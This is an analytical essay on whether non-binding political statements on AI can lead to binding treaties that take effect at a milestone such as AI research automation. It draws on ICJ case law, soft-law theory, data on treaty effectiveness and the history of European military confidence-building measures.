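# Non-binding political statements and the path to triggered AI agreements

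## What makes a statement binding, and what a triggered agreement needs

Governments that want to cooperate on a new danger can sign a treaty, which creates duties under international law, or issue a political statement, which does not. They have mostly issued statements on advanced artificial intelligence (AI). In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, for example, 28 countries and the European Union agreed that the most capable AI models could cause catastrophic harm, and resolved to work together on the risks. A government that signed and then did nothing broke no law. Suppose instead that a treaty required each member government to stop the largest training runs on its territory within thirty days once AI systems do most of the research at any leading AI company. (A training run is the long computation that produces a new model.) Governments would not have to stop any runs under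 this clause until AI systems reached that point. After that, a government that let the runs continue past the thirty-day deadline would be in breach of international law.

A treaty built around such a clause is a triggered agreement, meaning that its main duties begin only when a stated event or milestone occurs. It is an open question whether the many statements on AI bring one closer. A statement may be a stepping stone that makes a later treaty more likely or stronger, or it may be a substitute, where the demand for action fades after leaders sign it and the treaty never comes.

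### How courts tell a treaty from a political commitment

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets the ground rules for other treaties, defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is "governed by international law", "whatever its particular designation". The title therefore matters little, and a memorandum or an exchange of letters can be a treaty. But the definition is a bit circular, because it gives no test for whether international law governs a particular text. Courts have filled the gap by asking whether the states intended to take on legal duties or only to make a political commitment, a promise they intend to keep but that creates no duty under international law.

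Judges cannot observe intention directly, so they look for evidence of it. Two cases before the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court for disputes between states, show how much can depend on an informal document.

In May 1975 the prime ministers of Greece and Turkey met in Brussels and issued a joint communiqué about their dispute over the seabed of the Aegean. The next year Greece took the dispute to the International Court of Justice on its own, arguing that the communiqué gave the court power to hear it. In the 1978 judgment, *Aegean Sea Continental Shelf (Greece v. Turkey)*, the judges knew of no rule that prevents a communiqué from being a binding agreement. They therefore looked at its terms and the circumstances of its drafting, and found that neither country had accepted a referral by one side alone. Greece lost on that point because of what the two leaders had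 promised, rather than the format of the document.

Qatar and Bahrain had disputed islands, shoals and the waters between them for decades, and the King of Saudi Arabia had mediated since 1976. In December 1990, at a Gulf summit in Doha, the foreign ministers of the three countries signed a document headed "Minutes". Under its terms, the king would continue mediating until May 1991, after which the parties could take the dispute to the International Court of Justice. Qatar did so alone in July 1991. Bahrain objected that the minutes only recorded a negotiation. Its foreign minister testified that he had never thought his signature legally committed Bahrain, and that Bahrain's constitution would not have let him sign a binding agreement that took effect immediately.

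In the International Court of Justice's *Maritime Delimitation and Territorial Questions between Qatar and Bahrain* (1994), fifteen of the sixteen judges rejected these arguments. The minutes created rights and obligations because they listed commitments that both governments had accepted, some of them for immediate application, rather than just summarising a discussion. The minister had signed this text, so he could not say afterwards that he had meant only a "statement recording a political understanding".

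Mathias Forteau, who is studying non-binding agreements for the United Nations International Law Commission, a body of legal experts, argues in his second report (2025) that this last step did not rule out considering intention altogether. In his reading, the judges set aside what the ministers later said about their intentions, not what the two states intended when they signed. The Court's later case law fits that reading. In a 2018 case between Bolivia and Chile, it treated intention as central and said that, where the text has no express terms on the point, judges should examine all the evidence objectively.

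Wording is usually the best evidence of whether a statement is binding. Forteau collected the drafting habits of many foreign ministries, and they overlap a good deal. Portugal and Malaysia both treat "shall" and "agree" as treaty language, and "will" and "decide" as the language of political texts. Portugal also prefers "signatories" to "parties" and "sections" to "articles" when it does not want a treaty. But none of these words is decisive. In the South China Sea arbitration between the Philippines and China, the tribunal considered a 2002 declaration by China and the states of Southeast Asia. The declaration had a preamble and signatures, called the signatories "Parties", and in places said that they "undertake" to act. The tribunal still found it political, because most of it restated existing duties or listed what the states "may explore", and because papers from the negotiations showed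 that the drafters had not wanted a legally binding document.

Final clauses, which cover matters such as ratification and entry into force, are another clue to whether a text is binding. When Kenya and Somalia disputed the status of a memorandum of understanding about their maritime boundary, the Court treated the memorandum's entry-into-force clause as a sign that it was binding. The Court also noted that the ministers who signed had their governments' authority to do so.

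Registration with the United Nations carries less weight. It helped in the Kenyan case, where Kenya had asked for registration and Somalia took almost five years to protest. But the International Court of Justice drew no conclusion from Qatar's six-month delay in applying for registration. States may not rely on an unregistered treaty before United Nations bodies, but the treaty is just as binding between them.

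The simplest way to avoid such disputes is to state in the text whether the agreement is legally binding, though even this does not always settle the question. Forteau first proposed that an express statement by all the parties should be "sufficient" to show their intention. In 2026, the Commission's drafting committee weakened this to "normally sufficient". Its chair, Fife (2026), explained in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements* that other provisions, such as a clause sending disputes to a court, might contradict a sentence declaring the agreement not legally binding. Some members wanted such a sentence to create a formal presumption, while others feared that governments would then write whatever they liked in the rest of the text.

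A mostly non-binding text can also contain a binding provision. Santalova, in *The 77th Session of the ILC through the Eyes of Research Assistants*, mentions two codes of conduct, the Yaoundé Code and the Jeddah Amendment, that each disclaim legal force for all but one provision. Forteau had held that any binding provision makes the whole text a treaty, and has promised to address such exceptions in his commentary. A largely political declaration on AI might likewise carry one binding clause about a trigger, though lawyers have not settled what to call such a text.

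### Legal force is not precision, and neither is enforcement

Three properties of a text can vary separately: whether it creates legal duties, how exactly it describes what the signatories will do, and what happens to a signatory that ignores it. Ranking texts from weak to strong, with vague declarations at the bottom and enforceable treaties at the top, conflates these properties.

A text's precision does not determine whether it is binding. The International Labour Organization's 1981 convention on safety at work is a treaty, but its duties are general, and Pasqua, in *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance*, notes that it is unclear whether they can work in a workplace run with AI. States also make very detailed agreements that they intend to have only political effect, as the arbitrators in a dispute between Mauritius and the United Kingdom remarked. Such political agreements can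 work. From 1975, European governments gave one another advance notice of large military exercises under a text that was not a treaty.

Whether an agreement is binding is a separate question from whether it can be enforced. Malaysia told the United Nations that even its binding agreements often leave disputes to consultation or negotiation, with no court involved. An international court can hear a case only if the states have accepted its authority. In the Greek and Qatari cases, the judges were deciding whether the states had agreed to go to court, and had not yet reached the question of who owned the seabed. A state can break a treaty even if no court has the power to apply it. Pasqua defines soft law (a common name for non-binding norms) partly by its lack of direct legal enforcement, but that part of the definition also fits many treaties.

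Legal force matters even though there may be no judge to rule on a breach. A breach gives the other parties a legal complaint as well as a political one. A new government also inherits the duty and must follow the rules for leaving the treaty to end it, whereas it can drop a political commitment by announcing a change of policy. This difference is considerable for a duty that may lie dormant for years, because the ministers who signed may be long out of office when it is triggered.

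### Why tie duties to AI research automation?

AI research automation means AI systems doing a growing share of the work of building better AI systems, including writing code, designing and running experiments, and using the results to decide what to try next. People who worry about it expect a feedback loop in which better systems do research faster and so produce still better systems sooner. Progress would then depend mainly on computing power instead of a limited number of trained people. Researchers disagree about how strong the loop would be, since large experiments take time and hardware however clever the experimenter is. If it proved strong, governments might have months to respond to changes that used to take years, and fewer people inside the companies would understand how the newest systems were developed.

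A triggered agreement ties its duties to a technological milestone rather than a date because nobody knows which date to choose. If the date is too early, governments face restrictions before they see a need for them and will be tempted to postpone. If it is too late, the duties begin after the change they were supposed to govern. A milestone moves with the technology, and it also lets people with very different forecasts sign the same text. A minister who thinks automated research is thirty years away gives up little by promising to act when it arrives, and one who expects it next year has the promise in place in time.

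Triggers can cause disputes of their own, as the Doha minutes show. They too contained a trigger of a sort, the end of the king's mediation in May 1991. That date was easy to verify, but the two states disagreed about who could act once it had passed. An early draft had allowed "either of the two parties" to go to the Court, and Bahrain had insisted on changing this to "the two parties". The judges did not settle that point in 1994, and gave the two states five months to submit the whole dispute, jointly or separately. A milestone inside a private company will produce more litigation than a calendar date and three lines of text did, because someone has to measure it, and the country or company closest to it has the most to lose by admitting that it has been reached.

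### The five parts of a triggered agreement

A working triggered agreement needs a measured quantity, a threshold, an arbiter, a consequence and legal force. The clauses below are invented, and their numbers only show the kind of detail involved.

| Part | What it settles | Invented clause |
|---|---|---|
| Measured quantity | What everyone is watching | "The automated share is the proportion of a developer's AI research, counted in the hours skilled people would need for it, that AI systems complete without human help." |
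| Threshold | How much is enough | "The threshold is an automated share above 80 per cent at any one developer for three consecutive months." |
| Arbiter | Whose finding counts | "A panel of nine scientists shall decide by six votes whether a developer has crossed the threshold, and its decision is final." |
| Consequence | What must then happen | "Within thirty days of that decision, each Party shall halt the largest training runs on its territory until the Parties agree on safeguards." |
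| Legal force | Whether the duty is one of law | "This Agreement is binding under international law and enters into force when five states have ratified it." |

A triggered agreement is weakened in a different way by each missing part. Without a measured quantity, each government can interpret a threshold such as "most AI research" as it likes. Without an arbiter, each government judges its own companies, and the one in the lead can deny for a long time that the threshold has been crossed. Without a specified consequence, governments don't have to act on the panel's finding. A text with every part except legal force is a real possibility and might work for a while, but it depends on the goodwill of whoever is in power when the panel votes.

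These five parts are the standard for judging every text discussed below, including the Cold War ones. Few diplomatic texts will have all five, so it matters which ones a text has and whether later versions add more.

### Two ways a statement can harden

Suppose a group of governments declares, "We will follow the automation of AI research closely," and two years later replaces this with, "Each of us will publish, every June, the automated share at our five largest developers." The new sentence is still a political commitment, but outsiders can now check whether governments keep it. This is hardening in content, which means a commitment becomes more precise, demanding or checkable, whether or not its legal status changes. Hardening in legal form means replacing a political commitment with a binding agreement. This would happen if the governments put the original sentence into a treaty and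 ratified it, though the treaty would oblige them only to pay attention.

A text's legal force and its precision need not go together, and negotiators sometimes accept looser wording to get a binding text. A triggered agreement needs both. Governments could in principle work out its content, including the measured quantity, the threshold, the arbiter and the consequence, in political texts over several rounds before anyone ratifies anything.

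Writers on AI governance often describe hardening as already under way. Pasqua traces requirements in the European Union's AI Act of 2024 to ethics guidelines that an EU expert group wrote in 2019. The requirements do descend from the guidelines, but the EU already had institutions that could legislate for its members, whereas rival states have no legislature above them. Finding an idea in both texts also doesn't prove that the guidelines made the law more likely.

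Repeating a non-binding statement does not make it binding either. In the South China Sea case, the tribunal rejected China's argument that a series of joint statements with the Philippines had reinforced one another until they became binding. As Forteau's United Nations report recounts, the tribunal found that repeating aspirational political statements does not in itself turn them into a legally binding agreement. In 2018 the International Court of Justice similarly rejected Bolivia's argument that many acts, none of which individually obliged Chile to negotiate, could together create that duty. Governments could issue a declaration on AI at every summit for twenty years without taking on any legal obligation to one another, unless at some point they showed that they intended to be bound.

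## Stepping stone or substitute: the theory of soft law

Scholars were debating non-binding agreements long before there were any about AI. Much of their work is about why governments choose such agreements. A narrower question is whether a non-binding text makes a later treaty more or less likely. Each answer depends on several assumptions that could be wrong.

Kenneth Abbott, a law professor, and Duncan Snidal, a political scientist, supplied much of the vocabulary for discussing soft law in 2000. Shaffer and Pollack adopt their scheme in *Hard vs. Soft Law* (2010). In it, international rules vary in obligation (whether they bind), precision, and delegation (whether a third party makes decisions under them), and rules with more of each are "harder" law. The scheme fits the five parts of a triggered agreement fairly well. Legal force is obligation, the arbiter is a form of delegation, and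 the measured quantity, threshold and consequence are mostly matters of precision.

### The argument that statements are stepping stones

Governments that cannot agree on a treaty can often agree on a statement. In *Why are some international agreements informal?*, Lipson (1991) explains this in terms of reputation. A government that signs a treaty stakes its country's reputation on keeping it, which makes the promise more credible but also more damaging to break. It stakes less on an informal agreement. Informal agreements also usually need no ratification, so officials can conclude them quickly and quietly, and can change or drop them later. This speed and flexibility are an advantage when AI systems may improve a good deal between the first draft of a treaty and its entry into force.

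But governments can have flexibility without giving up legal force. The legal scholar Laurence Helfer points out that drafters can include clauses that let a treaty's members revise, adjust or renounce their commitments, and he compares these clauses to insurance policies. A triggered agreement is also flexible, since its members have few obligations until the milestone is reached. If a government says that AI is too uncertain for a treaty and then turns down a triggered one, it may just not want to be bound. However, even a flexible treaty has to get through national parliaments to be ratified.

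The next assumption is that governments learn from working under a statement. Their officials meet, find out what the others want, settle on definitions and perhaps try out a way of measuring. Some scholars add that repeated contact can change what governments want as well as what they know. Shaffer and Pollack accept that this happens, mainly where the powerful states already agree on a common approach. Where those states disagree about who should gain, Shaffer and Pollack expect officials to bargain over a non-binding text much as they would over a treaty, with less of the open exchange that informality was supposed to encourage. The United States and China are rivals in AI, so talks between them could easily turn into this kind of bargaining.

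Finally, governments have to turn what they learned into a binding agreement, and they may see no need to. Guzman and Meyer (2010), in *International Soft Law*, compare states with private companies. Companies often sign a non-binding letter of intent before a contract, but large companies rarely leave an important final deal unenforceable, while states routinely do. Guzman and Meyer give four reasons for this, which differ in how much room they leave for a later treaty.

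Sometimes states only need to coordinate. If every government is better off using the same rule as the others, none gains by deviating, and a non-binding statement that names the rule is enough. A shared format for reporting AI incidents might work this way without ratification.

Guzman and Meyer's second reason, loss avoidance, applies to promises that governments may be tempted to break. When a company breaks a contract and pays damages, the other side receives what the company loses. When a state breaks a treaty, its reputation suffers and other states may retaliate, but no other state gains what it loses, and retaliation also hurts the states that carry it out. Making a promise binding therefore prevents some breaches but makes the remaining ones more damaging for states collectively. States should leave the promise non-binding when they expect this extra damage to outweigh the benefit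 of the breaches prevented. By this reasoning, a treaty becomes more attractive as accidental breaches become rarer, and work under a non-binding statement could make them rarer by clarifying the duties.

States may also doubt that current rules will suit future conditions. If a rule is non-binding, a leading state can depart from it and invite the others to follow, which can be quicker than renegotiating a treaty. But a state can also depart from the rule purely for its own advantage. This would be a serious weakness in a triggered agreement, because the country closest to the threshold could announce that the threshold was out of date.

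Guzman and Meyer's last reason concerns non-binding interpretations of binding rules by international courts and organisations. These interpretations shape what every member of a treaty expects, including members that would never have agreed to them in a negotiation. This kind of soft law depends on an existing treaty, so it cannot explain how governments would reach one.

### The argument that statements are substitutes

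A government that announces an agreement gets good headlines and some relief from the pressure to act, whatever the agreement later achieves. If a non-binding statement brings much of this benefit and requires little in return, the government has less to gain from going on to a treaty. A statement could also make a treaty more likely, because campaigners and opposition parties can hold the government to a published promise, and the demand for action may grow after the summit. Theory alone cannot settle which effect is larger.

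Governments can also give up substance to make an agreement binding. Raustiala (2005), in *Form and Substance in International Agreements*, distinguishes whether an agreement is binding, how much change it requires, and how it provides for monitoring and sanctions. Negotiators can trade these features against one another. A government that insists on a treaty may have to accept weaker duties, and one that wants demanding duties may have to leave them non-binding. Raustiala cites the 2002 nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, which the White House described as codifying reductions that the two presidents had already announced. A campaign for a binding AI agreement could likewise win a treaty that requires little beyond existing plans, while the more ambitious promises stay in non-binding declarations.

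It is unclear how much would be lost if a detailed political text replaced a treaty. *Raustiala on How International Law Works* (2008) discusses Guzman's view that calling a promise a treaty is like writing it on special red paper to show that it is serious. On that view, the overall level of commitment is what matters, and governments can raise it in other ways. Raustiala only partly agrees. The treaty label probably matters more for a triggered agreement than for most others, because the agreement's main duties may fall on a later government.

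A more general doubt is whether governments promise anything they would not have done anyway. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) respond to scholars who found that states mostly keep their treaties, even with little enforcement. They imagine a school board member who supports cuts to music teaching. She attends concerts in her own district, where orchestras now rehearse 75 per cent less, and in a district that made no cuts. She hears few mistakes in either and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras that rehearse less may have switched to easier pieces. Similarly, states may keep their treaties because they choose ones that are easy to keep.

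Downs and colleagues call the missing variable depth, meaning how far an agreement requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They use a simple model to show why deep agreements need enforcement. Two countries would each charge tariffs of 100 per cent without an agreement. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each does better still by cheating while the other complies. As the cuts deepen, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. With the payoffs they assume, a threat to suspend cooperation for two periods can sustain a 5 per cent cut, but even a threat to suspend it forever cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. A duty to halt the largest AI training runs would be very deep for a country in the lead, so by this reasoning governments would keep it only if breaking it carried a serious penalty.

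Some well-known agreements look shallow by this measure. SALT II, the 1979 nuclear arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, let the number of land-based missiles with several warheads grow by 40 per cent by 1985, and total weapons by 50 to 70 per cent. Those limits were close to what the two sides had planned anyway. The United States never ratified the treaty, and in 1982 the Reagan administration announced that it would not try to, yet both countries followed its rules for several years. Guzman and Meyer mention this as a puzzle. The two countries may have kept to the limits without legal force because doing so required little change to their plans.

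The nuclear and conventional arms treaties at the end of the Cold War are harder to reconcile with this thesis. START cut the long-range missiles and bombers it covered by about 30 per cent and their warheads by 40 per cent, with no provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues concede that such agreements may be real exceptions, but add that the Soviet political system was disappearing, so nobody can say what it would have built without the treaties. That is a fair point, but it makes their thesis hard to refute, because a defender could explain away almost any deep agreement by a change in politics. The thesis is also mostly about treaties. It gives a reason to distrust easy promises of every kind, but it doesn't show that a non-binding promise makes a binding one less likely.

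Shaffer and Pollack describe how governments that dislike an existing binding rule sometimes deliberately promote a new non-binding text to blur or weaken it. Governments are most likely to do this when they are unsure of their interests or lack the support for a rival treaty. Shaffer and Pollack (2011) extend the argument to international security. In one of their cases, military intervention for humanitarian purposes, states and others used non-binding pronouncements to undermine long-standing law on the use of force, and left that law less clear.

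In these cases, however, the binding rule came first. A government could promote a vague AI declaration to head off a treaty that does not yet exist, but that goes beyond what Shaffer and Pollack argue. Initial findings from an earlier project, published by the Carnegie Endowment (1999), suggest a more benign use of soft law. In the project's case studies, governments used soft law to fill gaps in binding agreements or to add to them, and seldom on its own. This is only mildly reassuring for AI, because there is so far little treaty law that a statement about the most capable models could supplement.

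### A worked example of credit and cost

Each argument can be right in different cases, and a small calculation with invented numbers illustrates what determines which one holds.

A government is considering an AI treaty. The treaty would give it protection from danger, worth D, and political credit, worth V. The drawbacks, which include lost commercial opportunities and the effort of negotiating, amount to C. The government signs if D + V is greater than C.

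If the government first joins a declaration on the same subject, the declaration uses up part of the credit for the treaty, an amount v, because voters and allies have already praised the government once. It may also lower the cost of the treaty from C to C′, for instance because officials have already agreed on definitions. The treaty is then worth D + V − v − C′, a change of (C − C′) − v, so the declaration makes the treaty more attractive only if it lowers the cost by more than it reduces the credit.

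In the table, D is 4, V is 5 and v is 3.

| Cost before the declaration (C) | Cost after it (C′) | Treaty's net value before | Treaty's net value after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7 | +1 | −1 | The government now refuses a treaty it would have signed |
| 8 | 5.5 | +1 | +0.5 | It still signs, but the treaty is less attractive than before |
| 8 | 4 | +1 | +2 | The treaty is more attractive than before |
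| 10 | 7 | −1 | −1 | It refuses either way |
| 10 | 5.5 | −1 | +0.5 | It signs a treaty it would have refused |

When the treaty costs 8, the government would have signed without a declaration, so a declaration can do harm by preventing the treaty. When it costs 10, the government would not have signed, and a declaration can make a treaty possible only by cutting its cost by more than 4, which is 3 to replace the credit and 1 to close the original gap. This suggests asking of any AI declaration whether the governments involved would have accepted a treaty at the time, and whether the declaration left behind anything that lowers the cost of a treaty, such as an agreed measurement or a working inspection team. A declaration that only expresses concern uses up credit and barely lowers that cost.

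The example holds D fixed, although officials who study a danger together may come to take it more seriously, and an accident could renew the political credit for acting. It also describes an ordinary treaty, whereas governments that join a triggered agreement get the credit at signing and bear most of the burden only if the milestone is reached. The difficult decision therefore comes at the trigger, when they must take on the full burden long after the credit has faded.

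### Why history is hard to read

What followed earlier declarations is a biased test of the two arguments, because people remember the successes. When a declaration leads to a treaty, diplomats and historians describe it as the first step, but almost nobody writes about one that led nowhere.

To judge whether declarations serve as stepping stones to treaties, one must know how often treaties follow declarations and how often they arise without them. Suppose that a historian finds twenty treaties that each began as a declaration, in a period when governments issued 200 declarations. That is a success rate of one in ten. If governments also concluded treaties on one in ten comparable subjects where they had issued no declaration, the declarations made no difference on average.

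Finding comparable subjects is harder, because governments choose where to issue declarations. Where they already agree, they may issue one and soon afterwards sign a treaty they would have signed anyway, and people wrongly credit the declaration for the treaty. Where they are deeply divided, they may issue a declaration because they cannot agree on a treaty, and people later blame the declaration for the lack of one. Judging a declaration's effect in either case requires knowing what governments would have done without it, which nobody observes.

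Researchers have done little to get around these problems. Koremenos (2011) knew of no systematic test of the argument, made by Lipson and others, that some cooperation is best left informal. Counts of non-binding agreements, such as those now available for the United States, show how common these agreements are, but not what would have happened without them.

### What the data on treaties show

The evidence on whether treaties themselves work is more systematic, and it matters here because a stepping stone is only as valuable as the treaty it leads to. The largest study is *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), by Steven Hoffman, a professor of global health and law, and colleagues. Hoffman summarises it in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Over ten years the team searched 11 databases,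 went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that had measured a treaty's effects quantitatively. Only about 82 gave enough detail for the team to combine their results, according to Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, an interview with the co-author Mathieu Poirier, and the analysis covered 53 treaties.

The team put the results on a common statistical scale to compare outcomes as different as trade flows and child labour, then looked for patterns by field and by treaty design. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, reports that only treaties on trade and finance made measurable progress towards their aims. The team found no such effect for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security. In those five fields, enforcement mechanisms such as financial sanctions or expulsion were the only design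 feature associated with better results. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference.

This fits what Downs and colleagues would expect, and it is discouraging for an AI treaty that relied on reporting alone. But the study has limits that matter for AI. Its results are averages by field, so they do not show what share of treaties failed. The 53 treaties are a tiny part of the more than 250,000 that exist, and researchers probably chose them partly because good data were available. The team also left out bilateral treaties, including the arms agreements between Washington and Moscow. Poirier and Hoffman say that some treaties may look ineffective because nobody has studied them rigorously enough, and that the quality and breadth of the evidence must improve.

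Cause and effect are also hard to separate because countries choose which treaties to join, and a repressive government may join a human rights treaty for the diplomatic rewards. The team found that the Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with worse human rights practices and more child labour. The treaty may have done harm, or conditions may have been getting worse for other reasons in some of the countries that joined. The link between enforcement and success is uncertain for the same reason, since governments may accept sanctions mainly in treaties they already expect to keep. The team's published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, had already listed enforcement among its planned comparisons, so there is less reason to suspect that the team went looking for this link after seeing the results.

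Studies that measured a treaty's effects from its signing found larger effects than studies that measured them from ratification, and studies that started from its entry into force found none. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiating and signing may influence governments more than the legal duty does. If so, a declaration might achieve much of what a treaty can, since leaders negotiate and sign declarations too. But governments may change their behaviour at signing because they expect the treaty to bind them soon, which a declaration would not do. Poirier and Hoffman's study cannot separate these explanations, because it did not compare treaties with non-binding texts.

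For now, the better evidence comes from single cases where records show what governments would accept at each stage and what changed their minds. Europe's military confidence-building measures are a good first case because the same group of governments rewrote them several times over more than three decades.

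## Hardening in content: European confidence-building measures, 1975 to 2011

An army gathering for a large exercise looks much like an army gathering to attack. In the summer of 1968 the Soviet Union and its allies held manoeuvres in and around Czechoslovakia, and in August they invaded it. Diplomats later devised confidence-building measures, partly to make exercises less alarming. Measures such as advance notice, observation or a hotline let a state show its rivals that it is not preparing to attack.

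European governments, the United States and Canada first agreed on confidence-building measures at Helsinki in 1975. They revised the measures at Stockholm in 1986 and then in a series of Vienna Documents, the latest from 2011. The promises became far more precise and much easier to check, but they never became a treaty.

### Helsinki: notice on a voluntary basis

The Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE) brought together 35 states from both sides of the Cold War. Most of its *Final Act* (1975) concerns borders, trade and human rights. In a short section on military matters, the governments promised to give one another at least 21 days' notice of any manoeuvre of more than 25,000 troops, including its purpose, area and approximate dates. The Soviet Union's promise covered only manoeuvres within 250 kilometres of its European frontiers. Governments could choose to report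 smaller manoeuvres too. They would invite observers "voluntarily and on a bilateral basis", and the host decided how many came and on what conditions.

This promise already had three of the five parts of a triggered agreement: a measured quantity (troops), a threshold (25,000) and a consequence (giving notice). But nobody was assigned to check the numbers, and the drafters deliberately avoided legal force. They wrote that the measure "rests upon a voluntary basis", and described the Final Act as "not eligible for registration" under the article of the United Nations Charter that covers treaties. The OSCE, as the CSCE has been called since 1995, calls it "politically binding", diplomats' usual phrase for a political commitment.

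Expectations were low. An American government briefing from the time, now in the Ford Library, called the measures "modest but significant" and noted that the smaller European countries had pressed for them. The Los Angeles Times wrote in 1986 that compliance had ranged from spotty to non-existent.

### How governments got from Helsinki to Stockholm

In the Final Act, governments committed to meet again, starting at Belgrade in 1977, and said that experience with the measures "could lead to developing and enlarging" them. The Belgrade meeting ran from October 1977 to March 1978, according to the National Defense University's chronology, and added no new military measures. The next, in Madrid, opened in November 1980 and lasted almost three years, during one of the tensest periods of the Cold War.

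At Madrid the governments agreed to hold a separate conference on military measures and set its terms. The measures had to matter militarily, come with adequate verification and cover the whole of Europe, including Soviet territory as far as the Urals. They also had to be "politically binding", so the governments had settled the legal form before negotiating any of the content. They wanted much stricter promises than those of 1975 but did not want a treaty.

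The conference opened in Stockholm in January 1984. Within a week, NATO members had proposed 45 days' notice, much lower thresholds and on-site inspections. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1986), the two sides then spent eighteen months arguing about whether to adopt concrete measures at all. The Soviet Union and its allies preferred general declarations.

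Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985 and met President Reagan at Geneva that November. Working groups at Stockholm began serious drafting around the same time. But a strong agreement did not look possible until late summer 1986, when the Soviet Union signalled that it would accept inspectors on its territory.

The remaining bargaining was largely over numbers. In early September the Soviet Union wanted compulsory invitations to observers to start at 18,000 troops, while NATO wanted 6,000, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Tough Security Issues Remain, but Optimism Marks Last Days of Stockholm Talks*. They settled on 17,000. For advance notice they chose 13,000 troops or 300 tanks. NATO made most of the concessions on these figures, the Los Angeles Times reported, though its military advisers thought the difference would matter little in practice. The Madrid terms required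 the conference to end on 19 September, so the delegates stopped the clock that evening and reached agreement on the 22nd.

The inspections were the biggest change. A government that doubted another's compliance could name an area and send up to four inspectors. The host had no right to refuse unless it had already accepted three inspections that year, though it could keep the inspectors out of sensitive sites. It had to reply within 24 hours of the request and admit them within 36. It could dispute the reasons for the inspection, but not delay it on those grounds. The inspectors then had 48 hours to inspect the area, from the ground or the air, and sent their report to all 35 governments.

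Because of the review meetings, diplomats had a forum and a detailed Western proposal ready when Soviet policy changed. The meetings don't explain the change itself, because the West had been making the same proposal since January 1984 without success. Years of talks may have made inspection seem less threatening in Moscow, but the State Department's history gives no direct evidence of this. The cautious reading is that the scheduled meetings made an agreement quicker and more detailed once a new leader wanted one. That was still a useful result from a clause that governments gave up almost nothing to accept in 1975.

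### The Vienna Documents

The CSCE's *Document of the Negotiations on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1990), the first Vienna Document, went further. Governments agreed to exchange data on their forces each year, including the location, authorised strength and main weapons of each brigade or regiment. Other governments could check these figures through evaluation visits. A country had to accept one visit a year for every sixty units it reported, up to fifteen visits. Two visitors could come at five days' notice and spend up to twelve hours with a unit, starting with a briefing from its commander. The governments also agreed to meet every year to discuss how the measures were working.

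The 1990 edition did not change the thresholds for giving notice of exercises and inviting observers. The 1992 edition, which the research archive CVCE reproduces, lowered both thresholds and for the first time limited how many large exercises a country could hold. In the OSCE (2005) text of the 1999 edition, the thresholds also cover armoured vehicles and artillery, and a government no longer has to give reasons for an inspection.

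| Text | Advance notice | Compulsory invitations to observers | Checks | Limits on the largest exercises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helsinki, 1975 | More than 25,000 troops; 21 days | None | None | None |
| Stockholm, 1986 | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks; 42 days | 17,000 troops | Inspections | Above 40,000 troops, only if announced a year ahead; above 75,000, two years ahead |
| Vienna, 1990 | Same as 1986 | Same as 1986 | Inspections, yearly data exchange, evaluation visits | Above 40,000 troops, only if announced two years ahead |
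| Vienna, 1992 | 9,000 troops or 250 tanks; 42 days | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | Same as 1990 | One above 40,000 troops or 900 tanks every two years |
| Vienna, 1999 | 1992 figures, or 500 armoured vehicles, or 250 artillery pieces | 1992 figures, or 500 armoured vehicles, or 250 artillery pieces | Inspections no longer need stated reasons | One every three years |
| Vienna, 2011 | Same as 1999 | Same as 1999 | Small procedural changes | Same as 1999 |

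Suppose, for example, that a country sent two brigades, with 15,000 troops and 260 tanks in all, to train near a border. In 1975 it could have done so without telling anyone. Under the Stockholm rules it would have had to give 42 days' notice, but would not have had to invite observers. From 1992 it would also have had to invite observers from every other participating state, and the exercise would have counted towards an annual limit of six exercises of that size or larger.

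Some of this strictness probably required little change from governments. By 1992 the Soviet Union and its alliance were gone, armies were shrinking, and few governments still planned exercises with more than 40,000 troops. By Downs and colleagues' measure, most of the depth came from Stockholm, because its inspection rules opened Soviet territory before the Cold War ended.

The rules also made an exception for exercises that a government called without warning its own troops. The government did not have to give 42 days' notice and could inform the others as the exercise began. It had to admit observers only if the exercise lasted more than 72 hours. Governments agreed to this exception at Stockholm and kept it in the Vienna Documents, presumably because armies need to test whether they are ready for a surprise. The exception later caused friction. The Russian think tank PIR Center (2022)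 published an analysis recommending more openness about Russia's unannounced combat readiness checks to address Western concerns.

After 1999 the content almost stopped hardening. The OSCE's *Vienna Document 2011* presents that year's edition as the end of an eleven-year deadlock, but the changes were mostly procedural. They included better briefings for inspectors and updated rules for air base visits (OSCE Magazine, 2012). A summary by the Bulgarian Ministry of Defence (2018) confirms that the main thresholds stayed the same. Governments made a few more amendments in 2012 and 2013, according to the Wikipedia article *Vienna Document*, and full updates ended after Russia's first attack on Ukraine in 2014.

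Each side still wanted to add more. The analysis in the PIR Center journal proposed that Russia ask for information about forces that rotate through other countries, measures on naval forces, and inspections of American missile defence bases in Europe. Every change needed consensus, so any government could hold up the others' proposals to get its own. Governments can use regular meetings to tighten their promises, but only if they want to.

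In *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, Miotto argues that states should draw on the Vienna Document to develop similar measures for military AI. The yearly data exchange and the visits would be the most useful parts to copy, but also the hardest. Inspectors can count tanks from a helicopter, but they would learn much less about an AI model by flying over the building that houses it.

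### The treaties negotiated beside it

Two binding agreements on European armies followed Stockholm. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, signed in Paris on 19 November 1990, limited the weapons that the two alliances could keep between the Atlantic and the Urals. The Open Skies Treaty, signed in March 1992, let its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. The political commitments continued alongside these treaties. Governments adopted the first Vienna Document only two days before they signed the conventional forces treaty, and they kept revising it for another two decades, so the dates don't support the idea that political commitments grew into treaties.

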